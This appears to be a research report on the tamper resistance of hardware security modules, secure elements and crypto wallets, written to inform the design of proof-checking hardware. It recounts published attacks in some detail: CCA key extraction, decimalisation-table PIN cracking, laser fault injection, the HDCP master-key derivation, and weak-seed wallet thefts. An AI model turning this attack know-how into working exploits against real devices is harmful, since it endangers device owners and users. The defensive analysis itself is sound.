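The effect on speed depends on the design and the program. *Secure Scattered Memory* proposes replacing the conventional tree with a scheme based on secret sharing, and reports that this prevents replay attacks while running 10% slower than AES-XTS. In 2022, *SecDDR* proposed protecting the connection between the processor and the memory modules, and warned that an attacker could leave old data in memory by interfering with commands, much as DDRop later did. De Meulemeester and Wilke suggest building memory into the processor's package, but this limits the amount of memory and makes it hard to upgrade.

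A proof checker could probably avoid most of these drawbacks. Cloud companies want to protect a terabyte because their customers run large programs, whereas a simple checker might fit in the 96 megabytes that the original SGX protected. If it fit entirely in memory on the chip, attackers would have no external memory traffic to target. Protecting an AI model and its data would still require much more memory.

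The original SGX could detect when memory contents had been replaced with older copies, but Foreshadow and Plundervolt still broke it by attacking the processor itself. Besides this protection, a proof checker would need a chip that runs no untrusted software and can detect changes in its supply voltage, which would make it more like a hardware security module than a cloud server.

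## Have hardware security modules held up better?

A hardware security module (HSM) blocks most of the attacks that researchers used against Intel's and AMD's servers. Its memory is inside the same sealed case as its processor, so there is no exposed socket for an interposer, and a battery keeps its tamper alarms working when the power is off. From 2000 to 2005, Anderson and his students tried hard to attack the IBM 4758, the leading bank module of the time. Anderson wrote in 2020 that they had never worked out how to attack its hardware, but they did extract keys by sending it commands it was programmed to execute.

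### How the enclosure works

The first bank HSMs relied on a switch that cut power to the key memory when the lid was opened. Attackers cut through the casing, so makers added light sensors and tilt switches, then set the electronics in hard epoxy. Scraping off the epoxy was supposed to damage the parts inside, but Anderson reports that a patient attacker could clear it with a knife and attach a probe to a chip.

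In the 1980s, IBM responded with a barrier that could sense damage. Its µABYSS module had four layers of wire, each 80 micrometres thick, wound around the electronics and embedded in epoxy. Cutting a wire erased the keys. But slow sandblasting can expose the wires without breaking them, and an attacker can then bridge them. In 2018 Skorobogatov used acid and masking to reach a live, battery-powered chip behind similar wiring in a Vasco login token.

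The 4758 replaced the wires with four overlapping zigzag conductors in a urethane sheet. The material around the sheet is chemically similar to it, so an attacker has trouble finding the conductors, and anything that removes the material is likely to break them. An aluminium shield inside the sheet blocks radio emissions, and a filter on the power supply removes signals that might reveal the computation.

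The other sensors protect the memory. Below about −20 °C, static RAM can keep its contents without power for several seconds, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze a module, cut through the barrier and read the keys before they faded. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, the 4758 erases its keys when it gets cold, and it has a radiation sensor because X-rays can have a similar effect on memory. Keys can also leave a lasting trace if they stay in one place in memory. In one older module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90% of the relevant bits reappeared when the power came on. Designers avoid this by moving the keys around.

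IBM put the 4758's batteries outside the sealed core so that nobody would have a legitimate reason to open the core, which was meant to stop service engineers from disabling the alarm. Anderson says that once someone penetrates the barrier, the module "becomes a door-stop". He described IBM's later 4765 as not hugely changed apart from bug fixes. CircuitNet reports that IBM and the materials company Gore developed a package that met the physical requirements of FIPS 140-2 level 4.

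Erasing a key thoroughly is difficult, even with explosives. Anderson and Kuhn recount that the US military tested a self-destructing control device, carried on airborne command posts, that blew up when someone tampered with it. Chip fragments a millimetre across survived the blast, so programmers rewrote the software to store each key as two components more than a millimetre apart.

### Guessing encrypted instructions

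The Dallas DS5002FP, a processor used in payment terminals and pay-TV equipment, applied the same idea to a cheaper device. It kept its encryption key in a battery-backed register and erased the key if an alarm went off. One version had a metal layer to stop microprobing. A European signals agency called the DS5000 series the most secure processors on general sale.

To save space, the processor kept its program encrypted in an ordinary external memory chip. Markus Kuhn attacked the connection between the two chips in a student laboratory. He could not read the encrypted program, but he could replace parts of it with guesses and watch what the processor did.

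The cipher worked on one byte at a time, so each encrypted byte had only 256 possible values. Kuhn looked for a pair of bytes that the processor would decrypt into an instruction to output the byte that followed. There are 65,536 pairs, and at 300 attempts a second he could try them all in under four minutes. He then fed in all 256 values of the next byte and recorded each output, which gave him the decryption table for that address. Neighbouring addresses took fewer than 2,500 attempts each, or about eight seconds. With tables for a few consecutive addresses, he could encrypt a short program that printed the memory.

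The attack took less than three months to develop and needed about $300 of equipment besides a PC. It worked because the processor ran whatever it decrypted without checking who had written it, so Kuhn did not have to touch the metal layer or find a mathematical weakness in the cipher. Server SGX and SEV-SNP also lack this check, but their ciphers work on 16 bytes at a time, which makes Kuhn's method of guessing infeasible.

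### Getting keys out with permitted commands

The 4758 had no such memory outside its case, and its operating system had been formally verified. Its weakness was in the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), the IBM program that most banks ran on it. Each CCA command was reasonable on its own, but an insider could combine several to do something the designers had not meant to allow.

The CCA exported a bank's secret keys only after encrypting them with another key, called an exporter key, so an attacker needed an exporter key whose value he knew. These were Triple DES keys, each made of two 56-bit halves. Triple DES encrypts with the first half, decrypts with the second and encrypts with the first again. If the halves are identical, two of these steps cancel out, and the result is the same as encrypting once with a single 56-bit key. The CCA allowed such keys for compatibility with older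 systems.

The $995 circuit board that Clayton and Bond used in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* would have taken 69 years to search every 56-bit key. They shortened the search by looking for many keys together. The CCA built keys by combining parts that different bank officers typed in, so one officer could combine an unknown part with each of 16,384 known numbers, producing 16,384 keys with known differences between them. The module encrypted the same test value under each key, and the board checked every guess against all the results at once. Finding a match then took about 37 hours on average (69 years divided by 16,384), and any one key revealed the rest.

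Clayton and Bond used this method to find exporter keys with identical halves. The CCA also let them swap halves between keys, which gave them a full Triple DES exporter key whose value they knew. The module then exported the bank's keys encrypted under that key.

According to the University of Cambridge account, the attack needed about 20 minutes with the module, one person's permission to combine key parts and about two days of computing. In February 2002 IBM released a new version that separated permission to alter a key from permission to test it, and stopped the conversion of keys with identical halves. Customers who wanted the upgrade for other reasons could turn these fixes off in the settings.

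The flaws were in the specification, so a proof that the CCA matched its specification would not have revealed them. A designer would have had to state the real goal, that no sequence of commands reveals a key to one person acting alone, and prove that the CCA met it. Such a proof is more manageable for a proof checker, which might need only one everyday command that takes a request and a proof and returns a signature or a refusal. The commands for backing up the key, replacing the rule and updating the software would need the most care.

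### Fifteen guesses instead of 5,000

HSMs also check customers' PINs for banks. The module returns only yes or no, so a dishonest programmer who tried PINs one by one would need about 5,000 attempts on average. *Decimalisation table attacks for PIN cracking* (Bond and Zieliński, 2003) describes an attack that reduces this average to 15.

In a common method from IBM, the module calculates a PIN by encrypting the account number and keeping the first four digits of the result. These digits are hexadecimal, so a "decimalisation table" converts any letters (A to F) to ordinary digits. The usual table changes A to 0, B to 1 and so on, so 3F7C becomes 3572. Many HSMs let the calling program supply the table, because nobody had thought of it as sensitive.

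Suppose a programmer supplies a table that converts 7 to 1 and everything else to 0, then tries the PIN 0000. The module accepts it only if the real PIN contains no 7. Ten such trials, one for each digit, show which digits are in the PIN and leave at most 36 possible arrangements. Bond and Zieliński needed only 15 trials on average to find a PIN, because they chose each table based on earlier results. That is close to the best possible, since a yes-or-no result can at most halve the candidates, and reducing 10,000 PINs to one takes more than 13 halvings.

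A programmer making 60 queries a second could learn about 7,000 PINs in a half-hour lunch break, compared with 24 by ordinary guessing. With a withdrawal limit of £300 per card, the possible theft rose from £7,200 to £2.1 million.

A proof checker could have the same flaw in how it handles its inputs. If its rule forbids every DNA sequence on a list, and the caller supplies the list, the caller can supply an empty one and prove that any sequence complies. Everything the rule refers to has to be as well protected as the rule itself.

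### Ordinary software bugs

Other attackers exploited programming mistakes. Mike Bond, Daniel Cvrček and Steven Murdoch reverse-engineered the software of another module, the Chrysalis-ITS Luna CA3, and found code that let them introduce a false verification key and use it to authorise the export of live keys.

In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger's security laboratory took complete control of an HSM. Their *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019) explains that the maker let customers run their own programs on the module, so the researchers installed a debugger and examined it from inside. They then sent it large numbers of slightly corrupted commands and found about 14 memory errors. One let an attacker who controlled the host server run any code on the module without a password. The researchers used it to extract every key, make the random number generator predictable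 and install a back door that survived software updates.

The module ran a version of Linux from 2009, and its main program had full administrative rights. The maker fixed the flaws. Ledger did not name the maker, but Anderson identifies the product as a Gemalto SafeNet ProtectServer. Surdhar (2019) confirms in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability* that Gemalto and its parent company, Thales, had disclosed working with Ledger.

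An independent review can find such bugs earlier. NCC Group (2018) audited the firmware for Google's Cloud Key Vault, which protects encrypted phone backups, and found one flaw that exposed the chip's internal memory and another that allowed unlimited guesses at a user's screen-lock code. Google fixed both during the audit.

### The nShield flaws of 2025

Entrust's nShield Connect is a server-sized appliance with an HSM card inside. Researchers who tested it in 2025 got through the outer box. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025) reports that someone with physical access could bypass the tamper label, open the chassis without leaving evidence and reach a debugging connector. It rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. NVD's *CVE-2025-59694* reports that an attacker could also permanently alter the firmware of the board that manages the chassis and influence how the appliance starts. NVD's *CVE-2025-59702*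 adds that an attacker with elevated privileges could falsify tamper events.

Entrust reports in *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) that the testers did not reach the keys. The company says that they entered the appliance through a USB port and did not access the HSM card, and that it has released an update. It had received no reports of real attacks, and it notes that customers are supposed to keep these devices in physically secure rooms.

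If Entrust is right, the inner enclosure worked as intended. A proof checker built entirely inside such a card could be designed on the assumption that the surrounding appliance is hostile. But an inspector who visited once a year and relied on the label and the tamper log could have been deceived, and inspection is one of the few defences available when the owner is the adversary.

### Paperclips and PIN terminals

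Certified tamper protection can also work as intended and still leave the valuable data outside the protected area. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined two terminals that British shops used for card payments, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each.

The Ingenico terminal had a tamper switch, a circuit-board layer of sensor mesh, and contacts that detected removal of the keypad. Its designers had also guarded against attackers who injected conductive liquid to fool the contacts. These measures protected the bank's keys fairly well, but the customer's PIN travelled unencrypted along a wire between the terminal and the card. The researchers reached that wire with a bent paperclip, through a compartment that the user could open. On the Dione terminal, they used a needle and a small drilled hole.

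Both terminals had passed Visa's evaluation. A terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per terminal, and the alternative criteria set similar limits on planting a device to steal PINs. Drimer and colleagues found that neither terminal met any of these criteria. They repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for a BBC programme and recorded a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off an alarm.

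They partly blamed incentives. Shops buy the terminals from a list that the banks approve, but customers suffer if a terminal is weak. Proof-checking hardware could have the same problem if AI companies chose and paid for devices meant to protect everyone else.

### Has anyone broken through a level 4 enclosure?

Most of these attacks bypassed the enclosure. Anderson wrote in 2020 that the best modules in banking and government withstood every known type of physical attack. His group's years of failed attempts on the 4758 are good evidence that such an enclosure is hard to get through.

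The lack of known breaks of level 4 enclosures is weak evidence that nobody can break them, because few people have tried. Ledger notes that HSMs are expensive and kept in secure places, so security teams seldom evaluate them and almost no independent information exists. If three capable teams each had a 60% chance of breaking an enclosure, all three would still fail about 6% of the time (0.4³), so three failures would be compatible with a fairly weak design. Teams also had less reason to persist while easier attacks on the software were available, and a state that succeeded would probably keep quiet.

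Thales, which makes HSMs, concedes in *Tamper Protection* that an attacker with unlimited resources and a well-equipped laboratory might breach the physical security of a stolen HSM. Anderson and Kuhn looked at how nuclear weapons are protected and concluded more bluntly that anyone who wants to be nearly certain that a key will not be lost "had better use explosives" and guard the device as well.

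The sensors may be a better target than the mesh. Cetin and colleagues argue that a system's power wiring can carry a disturbance to its target without affecting nearby sensors. But their argument is about FPGAs, and an HSM's shielding and power filter should make such an attack harder.

### Enclosures made of foil and radio waves

A battery-powered mesh protects a stored key only while the battery lasts. Researchers have designed enclosures that avoid storing the key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* examines one type, a foil containing a grid of electrodes. Small variations in manufacturing give every foil a different pattern of capacitance, a measure of how much charge its electrodes hold. The device measures this pattern when it starts and calculates its key from the result, so its memory holds no key to steal while it is off. A hole in the foil should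 change the pattern enough to make the key unrecoverable.

The electrodes are 100 micrometres wide and 100 micrometres apart, and *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) reports that a hole 300 micrometres across destroys at least two of them. Smaller holes may change the pattern less. The device has to correct small errors because no two measurements are exactly alike, so it might also correct the changes caused by a small hole and fail to detect it.

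An attacker may also be able to measure the remaining foil more accurately than the designers expected. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) sets a target of about 120 bits of uncertainty about the key after an attack, which would leave too many possible keys to search. It finds that better measuring equipment threatens this target and proposes hardware changes to prevent such measurements.

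The foil also offers less protection once the device is running, because the key is then in memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers enclosures for AI chips among other measures, warns that recalculating the key might take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks. It suggests adding active sensors that respond within milliseconds, but these would again require a battery to work when the external power is off.

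Radio waves could protect hardware much larger than a circuit card. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) proposes putting antennas inside a metal case and measuring how signals travel between them. A foreign object changes the reflections, so the system can detect a probe without mesh on every surface. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) says the earlier work demonstrated this on an entire 19-inch server under realistic conditions.

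Moving fans inside the server also change the reflections, and a detector that ignores them may also miss a careful intruder. The 2025 paper adds a panel that can alter how it reflects radio waves, and shows that tuning the panel can make detection more sensitive and more robust. But *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that detection tests of the radio prototype it cites used only metallic probes. Plastic and glass generally reflect radio waves less than metal, so the tests do not show whether the system would detect a tool made of either.

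## How have the chips that guard cryptocurrency held up?

Few outsiders get to attack an HSM, but anyone can buy a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to its owner's cryptocurrency. A thief who gets a key can move the money and stay anonymous, and nobody can reverse the payment, so one stolen key may be worth millions. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain payments, counted 207 attacks on cryptocurrency in the first half of 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Rival firms also attack each other's wallets and publish the results. Much of this work comes from Ledger Donjon, a laboratory that also broke the revised RP2350 and belongs to a company that sells wallets.

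A wallet creates a large random number, called a seed, from which it calculates all its keys. It then signs payments for anyone who enters the right PIN or password, much as a proof checker would sign for anyone who supplied a valid proof. The main difference is that a wallet's designers expect the attacker to be a thief, not the owner.

### Wallets built on ordinary chips

The cheapest design keeps the seed in a general-purpose microcontroller. Hériveaux explains in *Black Box Laser Fault Injection On A Secure Memory* that these chips, unlike secure elements, have only basic protection against someone reading out their memory.

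In January 2020, the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken showed that the basic protection was weak. Its researchers used voltage dips to extract the encrypted seed from the Trezor One and the Trezor Model T, the two wallets Trezor then sold. The attack took 15 minutes with the device and several hundred dollars of equipment. Kraken estimated that criminals could mass-produce a tool for it that would sell for about $75.

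The encryption depended on a PIN of one to nine digits. Attackers could then guess the PIN on their own computer without limit, as in the faulTPM attack, and even nine digits allow only a billion combinations. The Block's *Kraken Security Labs* reports that the flaw was in the hardware and could not be fixed. Owners could protect themselves by adding a long passphrase that the device did not store.

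### Three generations of the Coldcard

The Coldcard, a Bitcoin wallet from the company Coinkite, pairs a microcontroller with a separate security chip. Ledger Donjon attacked one model after another.

| Model | Security chip attacked | What the attack needed | What it yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mk2 | Microchip ATECC508A | One laser fault, plus data from the microcontroller | The PIN |
| Mk3 | Microchip ATECC608A | Two laser faults, plus an attack on the microcontroller | The seeds of one in three test wallets |
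| Mk4 | Analog Devices DS28C36 | Two laser faults | Part of the key that encrypts the seed, but no seed |

The Mk2's chip had a metal shield and sensors for voltage dips, but no defence against lasers. When Ledger Donjon's *Lit by Laser* (2020) described the laser attack, Coinkite replied that it had already changed the chip in the Mk3 and that the Mk2 was still safer than most wallets, but it could not repair the Mk2s it had sold.

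Hériveaux's two laser faults on the Mk3 exposed only the data in its security chip. The microcontroller encrypted the seed before storing it there, so an attacker also had to extract a secret from the microcontroller. Ledger Donjon tried the whole attack on three complete wallets in 2023 and recovered one seed, according to Coinkite's *Security Disclosure History*. Three trials are too few to estimate a success rate, but a risk of failure matters to an attacker who has only one target and may ruin it.

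Microchip responded with a revised chip, the ATECC608B. *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element* (Hériveaux, 2022) reported three new vulnerabilities in it. All versions used the same silicon, and Microchip had updated only the built-in program. The underlying weakness was in the permanent memory, which the new program could not change.

In the Mk4, Coinkite kept the Microchip part, which stores the encrypted seed, and added the DS28C36 from another maker. The key that decrypts the seed depends on secrets in both security chips and the microcontroller, so a thief has to break all three.

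### The DS28C36

Abdellatif and Hériveaux, in *DeepCover DS28C36*, describe spending several weeks scanning the new chip with single laser pulses without once reading the protected data they wanted. They suspected that it checked its protection setting more than once. To find out when, they borrowed a statistical test from side-channel analysis. They recorded 100,000 power traces while the chip handled a locked page of memory and 100,000 while it handled the same page unlocked, then compared the two groups at each moment:

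*t* = (*μ₀* − *μ₁*) / √(*s₀*²/*n₀* + *s₁*²/*n₁*)

Here *μ₀* and *μ₁* are the average power in the two groups, *s₀* and *s₁* the standard deviations, and *n₀* and *n₁* the numbers of traces. The test divides the difference between the averages by the difference that chance would typically produce. With 100,000 traces in each group, a difference of 2% of the noise's standard deviation gives a *t* of about 4.5. Chance alone would produce a *t* at least that large less than once in 100,000 comparisons.

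The chip's power consumption differed clearly at two points before it accepted or refused the request. One laser pulse at each point made the chip release locked pages 99% of the time. The researchers say the attack can be reproduced within a day.

A second check greatly slows an attacker when faults seldom work, but makes almost no difference when each fault works more than 99% of the time. The researchers spent weeks studying the DS28C36's second check, but after that it added very little work to each attempt. In their slides, Abdellatif and Hériveaux conclude that double checking is not enough by itself and advise makers to add unpredictable timing, which the chip lacked. Raspberry Pi's experience with the RP2350 suggests that such delays help only if the attacker cannot see them in the power trace.

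The attack worked on all 16 pages meant for users' data, including the two that the Coldcard uses. It failed on the pages that hold private signing keys, where the chip returned the same meaningless value each time. That is mildly encouraging for a proof checker, whose signing key would belong in such a page. But the researchers had designed the attack for the data pages and left the signing keys for future work.

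In *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4*, Coinkite thanked the researchers and called the result a validation of using chips from several vendors. The claim is partly justified. Researchers had already attacked the other two chips, but Coinkite's history, which runs to August 2026, records no recovery of a seed from a Mk4. Carrying out all three attacks on one wallet is harder than carrying out each on a fresh sample. If each attack had a 70% chance of working without ruining the chip, all three would succeed only 34% of the time.

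Splitting a key like this protects it best when it is not in use. The wallet has to combine the parts before it can sign, and an owner who knows the PIN can make it do so and attack only the microcontroller. A proof checker could avoid this weakness if each chip had its own complete key and the synthesiser required a signature from every chip.

### One decision in a Tangem card

The chips in the Coldcard are inexpensive parts that anyone can order. Tangem, another wallet maker, uses a stronger chip. Its wallet looks like a credit card and contains a Samsung secure element certified to Common Criteria level EAL6+. The card never reveals its master key and signs payments only for someone who has the password.

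In July 2026, Ledger Donjon's *Bypassing Tangem Card Security with a Laser Attack* reported that one laser pulse could let an attacker replace a Tangem card's password. Tangem sells its cards in sets of two or three that share a key, and an owner who forgets the password can use two of them together to set a new one. The researchers had neither Tangem's firmware nor any documentation for the chip, but they reasoned that the card must check whether an authorised recovery is under way, and that a fault during that check might reverse its result. They found the approximate moment of the check by comparing the chip's electromagnetic emissions during authorised and unauthorised resets.

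Samsung's defences made the search difficult. Faults aimed at the chip's memory either had no effect or set off its detectors. The chip also seemed to keep a permanent count of disturbances, and cards permanently stopped working after about 256 of them. The researchers got around this by cutting the power as soon as the chip began writing to its permanent memory, before it could finish. The method was imperfect, but it extended a card's life from a few minutes to more than a day. *Chypnosis* had exploited a similar weakness in an FPGA, whose alarm circuits never finished erasing its secrets.

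Once the researchers had narrowed the search to a promising part of the chip, they reset a password after about an hour. They repeated the attack on two more cards, and each took about two hours, including preparation. The equipment cost about $250,000. The initial study of the chip took a long time, but the laboratory does not say how long.

A card with a new password will sign whatever the attacker asks, so the attack worked without extracting the master key. A similar attack on a proof checker would make it skip the check rather than reveal its key. The attacker could then get a signature on anything, but would need to keep the device.

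Turning off password recovery did not help, because the firmware still contained the vulnerable check. Tangem cannot patch the cards because they cannot receive new firmware. Ledger Donjon recommends repeating the check and encoding its result redundantly. Experience with the DS28C36 suggests that extra checks would make the first attack slower to develop but might not prevent it.

As with IBM's 4758, the certificate covered the hardware, but the weakness was in software written by a different company or department, in this case Tangem's firmware. Designers who wrote their own proof checker for a certified chip would have to test the finished device against faults.

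### Tangem's reply

Tangem does not deny that the attack works. Nilov, the company's head of communications, argues in *Our Response to Ledger Donjon's Latest Report* that the report omits key details and that the risk to ordinary users is "virtually non-existent". He points out that an attacker needs the card, an expensive laboratory and considerable skill, and that the attack does not scale. He adds that there are no known losses from laser attacks on any hardware wallet. The Block's *Ledger researchers disclose Tangem card flaw* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that Ledger is one of its largest competitors.

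Ledger has a commercial reason to find and publicise flaws in Tangem's product. That calls for caution about how serious its laboratory, Ledger Donjon, makes the flaw sound, but it gives little reason to doubt the experiment, whose result Tangem accepts. Ledger Donjon itself says that only a lost or stolen card is at risk, because the attack leaves visible damage. An owner who notices the loss quickly can move the money with another card from the set. Someone attacking a proof checker they own would have no such deadline.

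Nilov also explains why the cards do not erase their keys when they detect an attack. Most of Tangem's customers choose to have no written copy of the seed, so a false alarm could cost them their money. A proof checker's designers could install a new key after a false alarm, so they could choose a more sensitive response. But an AI company that lost the use of a DNA synthesiser or a data centre at every false alarm would probably press them to make it less sensitive.

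### A secure element with a public design

Tropic Square, a sister company of Trezor, makes a secure element called TROPIC01 and, unlike Samsung, publishes its chip's hardware design and firmware. It gave Ledger Donjon samples to test, and in January 2026 the laboratory made the chip skip the signature check on its firmware. Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that the researchers could then run any program on the chip, but that the chip's storage for secrets proved "remarkably resilient".

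Trezor (2026), which uses the TROPIC01 chip in its Safe 7 wallet, says that an attack extracted some of the secrets stored in the chip. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way to extract one more, which affects the chip's PIN functions. According to Trezor, this does not expose a Safe 7 owner's PIN, money or backup, because the wallet does not depend on this chip alone. Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet* reports that existing chips cannot be patched and that a hardened revision is in production. Tropic Square plans to publish its full technical report in spring 2027, so outsiders cannot yet judge how close the attack came to the remaining secrets.

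Secure key storage would not protect a proof checker from this kind of attack. If the owner could replace the checker with a program that approved everything, that program could request signatures from the chip without reading the key.

### How thieves took the most money

Thieves caused the largest known loss from hardware wallets without breaking into a device. On 30 July 2026, they emptied 1,196 Bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking about $70 million. ThaiCERT's *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Vulnerability Linked to Bitcoin Theft* (2026) traces the theft to a mistake made in the Coldcard's firmware in March 2021. The microcontroller has a hardware random number generator, but the firmware had been creating seeds with a predictable software generator.

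According to Noqta, this reduced the randomness of a Mk3 seed to about 40 bits, compared with at least 128 in a normal one. An attacker trying a million seeds a second would get through all 2⁴⁰ in about 13 days. The same search would work on every affected Mk3, because the attacker could compare each result with all the addresses on the public blockchain. Noqta reports that four waves of theft took a total of about 1,816 bitcoins, worth around $115 million, from more than 5,200 addresses.

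Two reviews failed to identify Coinkite's mistake. In 2022 the company paid for a private review of the Mk4 that covered its random-number generation. In May and June 2026 it had an AI system review the firmware, which produced 85 possible findings. Investigators identified the mistake only after the thefts. Coinkite fixed the firmware the next day, but an update cannot strengthen a seed that already exists. A proof checker whose signing key came from a weak random-number generator would be just as exposed, however good its enclosure.

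Thieves have taken much larger sums from exchanges, including more than a billion dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from Bybit in 2025. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that they first compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, then altered the Safe{Wallet} web page that Bybit used to prepare its transactions. Bybit's executives were using hardware wallets, according to Digital Money Box's *How Coinkite Defines Cypherpunk Bitcoin Security*, a much weaker source. If so, the wallets protected their keys but still signed the fraudulent transaction, like the smart card in Anderson's example that is used to remortgage its owner's house.

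A wallet can reduce this danger by showing the owner what the transaction will do. In its *2025 Year in Review*, the security company Trail of Bits recommends a standard that lets hardware wallets display transactions in readable form. But the wallet must also sign exactly what it displayed. In 2026 Coinkite fixed a flaw that let an infected computer change a transaction after the owner had reviewed it and before the Coldcard signed it. A proof checker could fail in the same way if someone altered a request between the check and the signature.

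In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the company's account:

- In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection and replaced his computer, but the attackers had already learned whom he worked with.
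- In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews for a position at a company that did not exist, they sent him a coding test that contained malware.
- On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
- On 29 October they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Within four minutes they had emptied five wallets of 233 million XRP, and they then moved on to other currencies.

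Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, reports no evidence that any private key leaked. According to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), the company's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), but North Korea denied it.

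### Why did they go around the chips?

The Binance attackers spent five months on the theft and, if the FBI is right, had a state behind them. They chose to deceive engineers, which strongly suggests that deception was the easier way to get the money. But their choice is poor evidence that the chips would have withstood them, because they were working remotely and had no device to attack with a laser. Breaking a wallet in a laboratory also yields only the money its keys control, while an exchange's signing service could release billions.

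Nilov's point about the absence of known laser thefts has a similar limit. If someone stole a wallet and opened it in a laboratory, the owner would probably never find out how the thief got past the password. Still, if criminals had a cheap and quick attack on good secure elements, a pattern of losses would probably have appeared by now. An attack that takes $250,000 in equipment and months of work could stay rare because few stolen wallets hold enough to justify it. A state that wanted to defeat a particular proof checker would have no reason to care whether the attack made a profit.

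Proof checking might have stopped the Binance theft if the signing service had required proof that a customer had signed each withdrawal with their own key. The attackers would then have had to steal the customers' keys as well, or change the rule. Changing the rule might have been easier, since they already controlled the systems of two wallet developers. A proof checker therefore needs a rule that can't be changed with a developer's stolen credentials. If the checker's owner is the opponent, the owner's genuine credentials must not be enough to change it either.

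## When does breaking one device break them all?

A laser attack on a hardware wallet opens one wallet, whereas the Coldcard's weak random numbers let thieves search for every affected Mk3 seed at once. Engineers call a failure like the Coldcard's a class break, meaning that an attack worked out on one device opens every device of that kind. Schneier (2016) points out in *Class Breaks* that only one clever person has to find the attack, because software can then repeat it.

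Class breaks have three main causes:

- **A shared secret.** Every device holds the same key, or the keys are so closely related that a few of them reveal the rest.
- **A shared flaw.** Every device has its own key, but the same mistake in the design or the code exposes them all.
- **A key that is accepted everywhere.** Only one device loses its key, but distant computers trust whatever that key signs.

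### Pay-TV cards

A satellite broadcaster sends one scrambled signal to all its subscribers, so every subscriber's card has to produce the same descrambling key. Pirates who had read the software and keys out of one card could load them onto blank cards and sell the copies. The broadcaster could respond by switching to spare keys already on the cards. But a pirate who had read a card's whole memory had the spares too, and the broadcaster then had to replace every subscriber's card.

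### HDCP

HDCP is a system that encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Each device got a different key, but a central authority calculated all the keys from one secret 40-by-40 table of numbers.

Each device has a public number of 40 bits, exactly 20 of which are 1s. To make a player's private key, the authority adds the 20 rows of the table that match the 1s. For a screen, it adds the 20 matching columns instead. When a player and a screen connect, they exchange public numbers. Each then adds up the 20 entries of its own private key that match the 1s in the other's public number. Both get the sum of the same 400 table entries, which they use as their shared secret.

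For example, suppose a table has the rows (1, 4, 2), (3, 0, 5) and (6, 2, 1), and each public number selects two positions. A player with rows 1 and 2 has their sum, (4, 4, 7), as its private key. A screen with columns 2 and 3 has their sum, (6, 5, 3). The player adds its second and third entries, 4 + 7 = 11, and the screen adds its first and second, 6 + 5 = 11.

The weakness is that the keys are made only by addition. A player with rows 1 and 3 has the key (7, 6, 3), and one with rows 2 and 3 has (9, 2, 6). Someone who has extracted all three players' keys can add the first two and subtract the third:

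(4, 4, 7) + (7, 6, 3) − (9, 2, 6) = (2, 8, 4)

This is twice the first row of the secret table, and the other rows follow in the same way.

The real table has 40 unknown rows, so an attacker needs the keys of 40 devices whose public numbers are independent, meaning none is a combination of the others. In 2001, Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues showed in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* that a desktop computer could recover a working table from such keys in seconds. In their simulations, 40 random devices were enough about 30% of the time, and 50 were enough 99.9% of the time. Devices give out their public numbers freely, so an attacker can check for independence before opening any. The authority sold 10,000 keys for $16,000, so a manufacturer would not have had to open any devices.

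HDCP had a blacklist for stolen keys, but anyone with the table could evade it by making a new key. A pirate screen could also send the player's own public number back to it and calculate the matching private key. Blacklisting that number would have disabled the legitimate player.

The warning changed little. About five years later, CITP's *HDCP Could Have Been Better*, a post on a Princeton technology-policy blog, observed that Hollywood still planned to rely on HDCP. In 2010 a group of hackers carried out the attack. In *The Master Key*, two of them, segher and Wanda (2024), recount that they found seven to nine keys in firmware updates and that a colleague then bought about 45 graphics cards. The cards stored their HDCP keys encrypted, but every card of that design relied on the same built-in secrets, so one method worked on all of them. The group returned the cards for a refund and posted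 the table anonymously on a public website, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine. CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* called HDCP "a dead letter" because anyone could now eavesdrop on a connection or build an unlicensed device.

Crosby and colleagues trace the mistake to the designers' goal of using fewer than 10,000 logic gates, which led them to avoid standard public-key cryptography. A proof checker would have far more gates, so its designers could easily let each device generate its own random key.

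### ROCA

Keys that chips generate for themselves can still share a flaw. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, analysed RSA keys exported from Infineon smart cards in 2017 and found that the two secret primes behind each key both had the form

*p* = *kM* + (65537*ᵃ* mod *M*)

Here *M* is a known number, the product of the first few dozen primes (or more for longer keys), and only *k* and *a* vary. Infineon probably chose this method because finding a prime by testing random numbers is slow on a small chip. The researchers worked out the formula from statistical patterns in the keys, without seeing the company's code.

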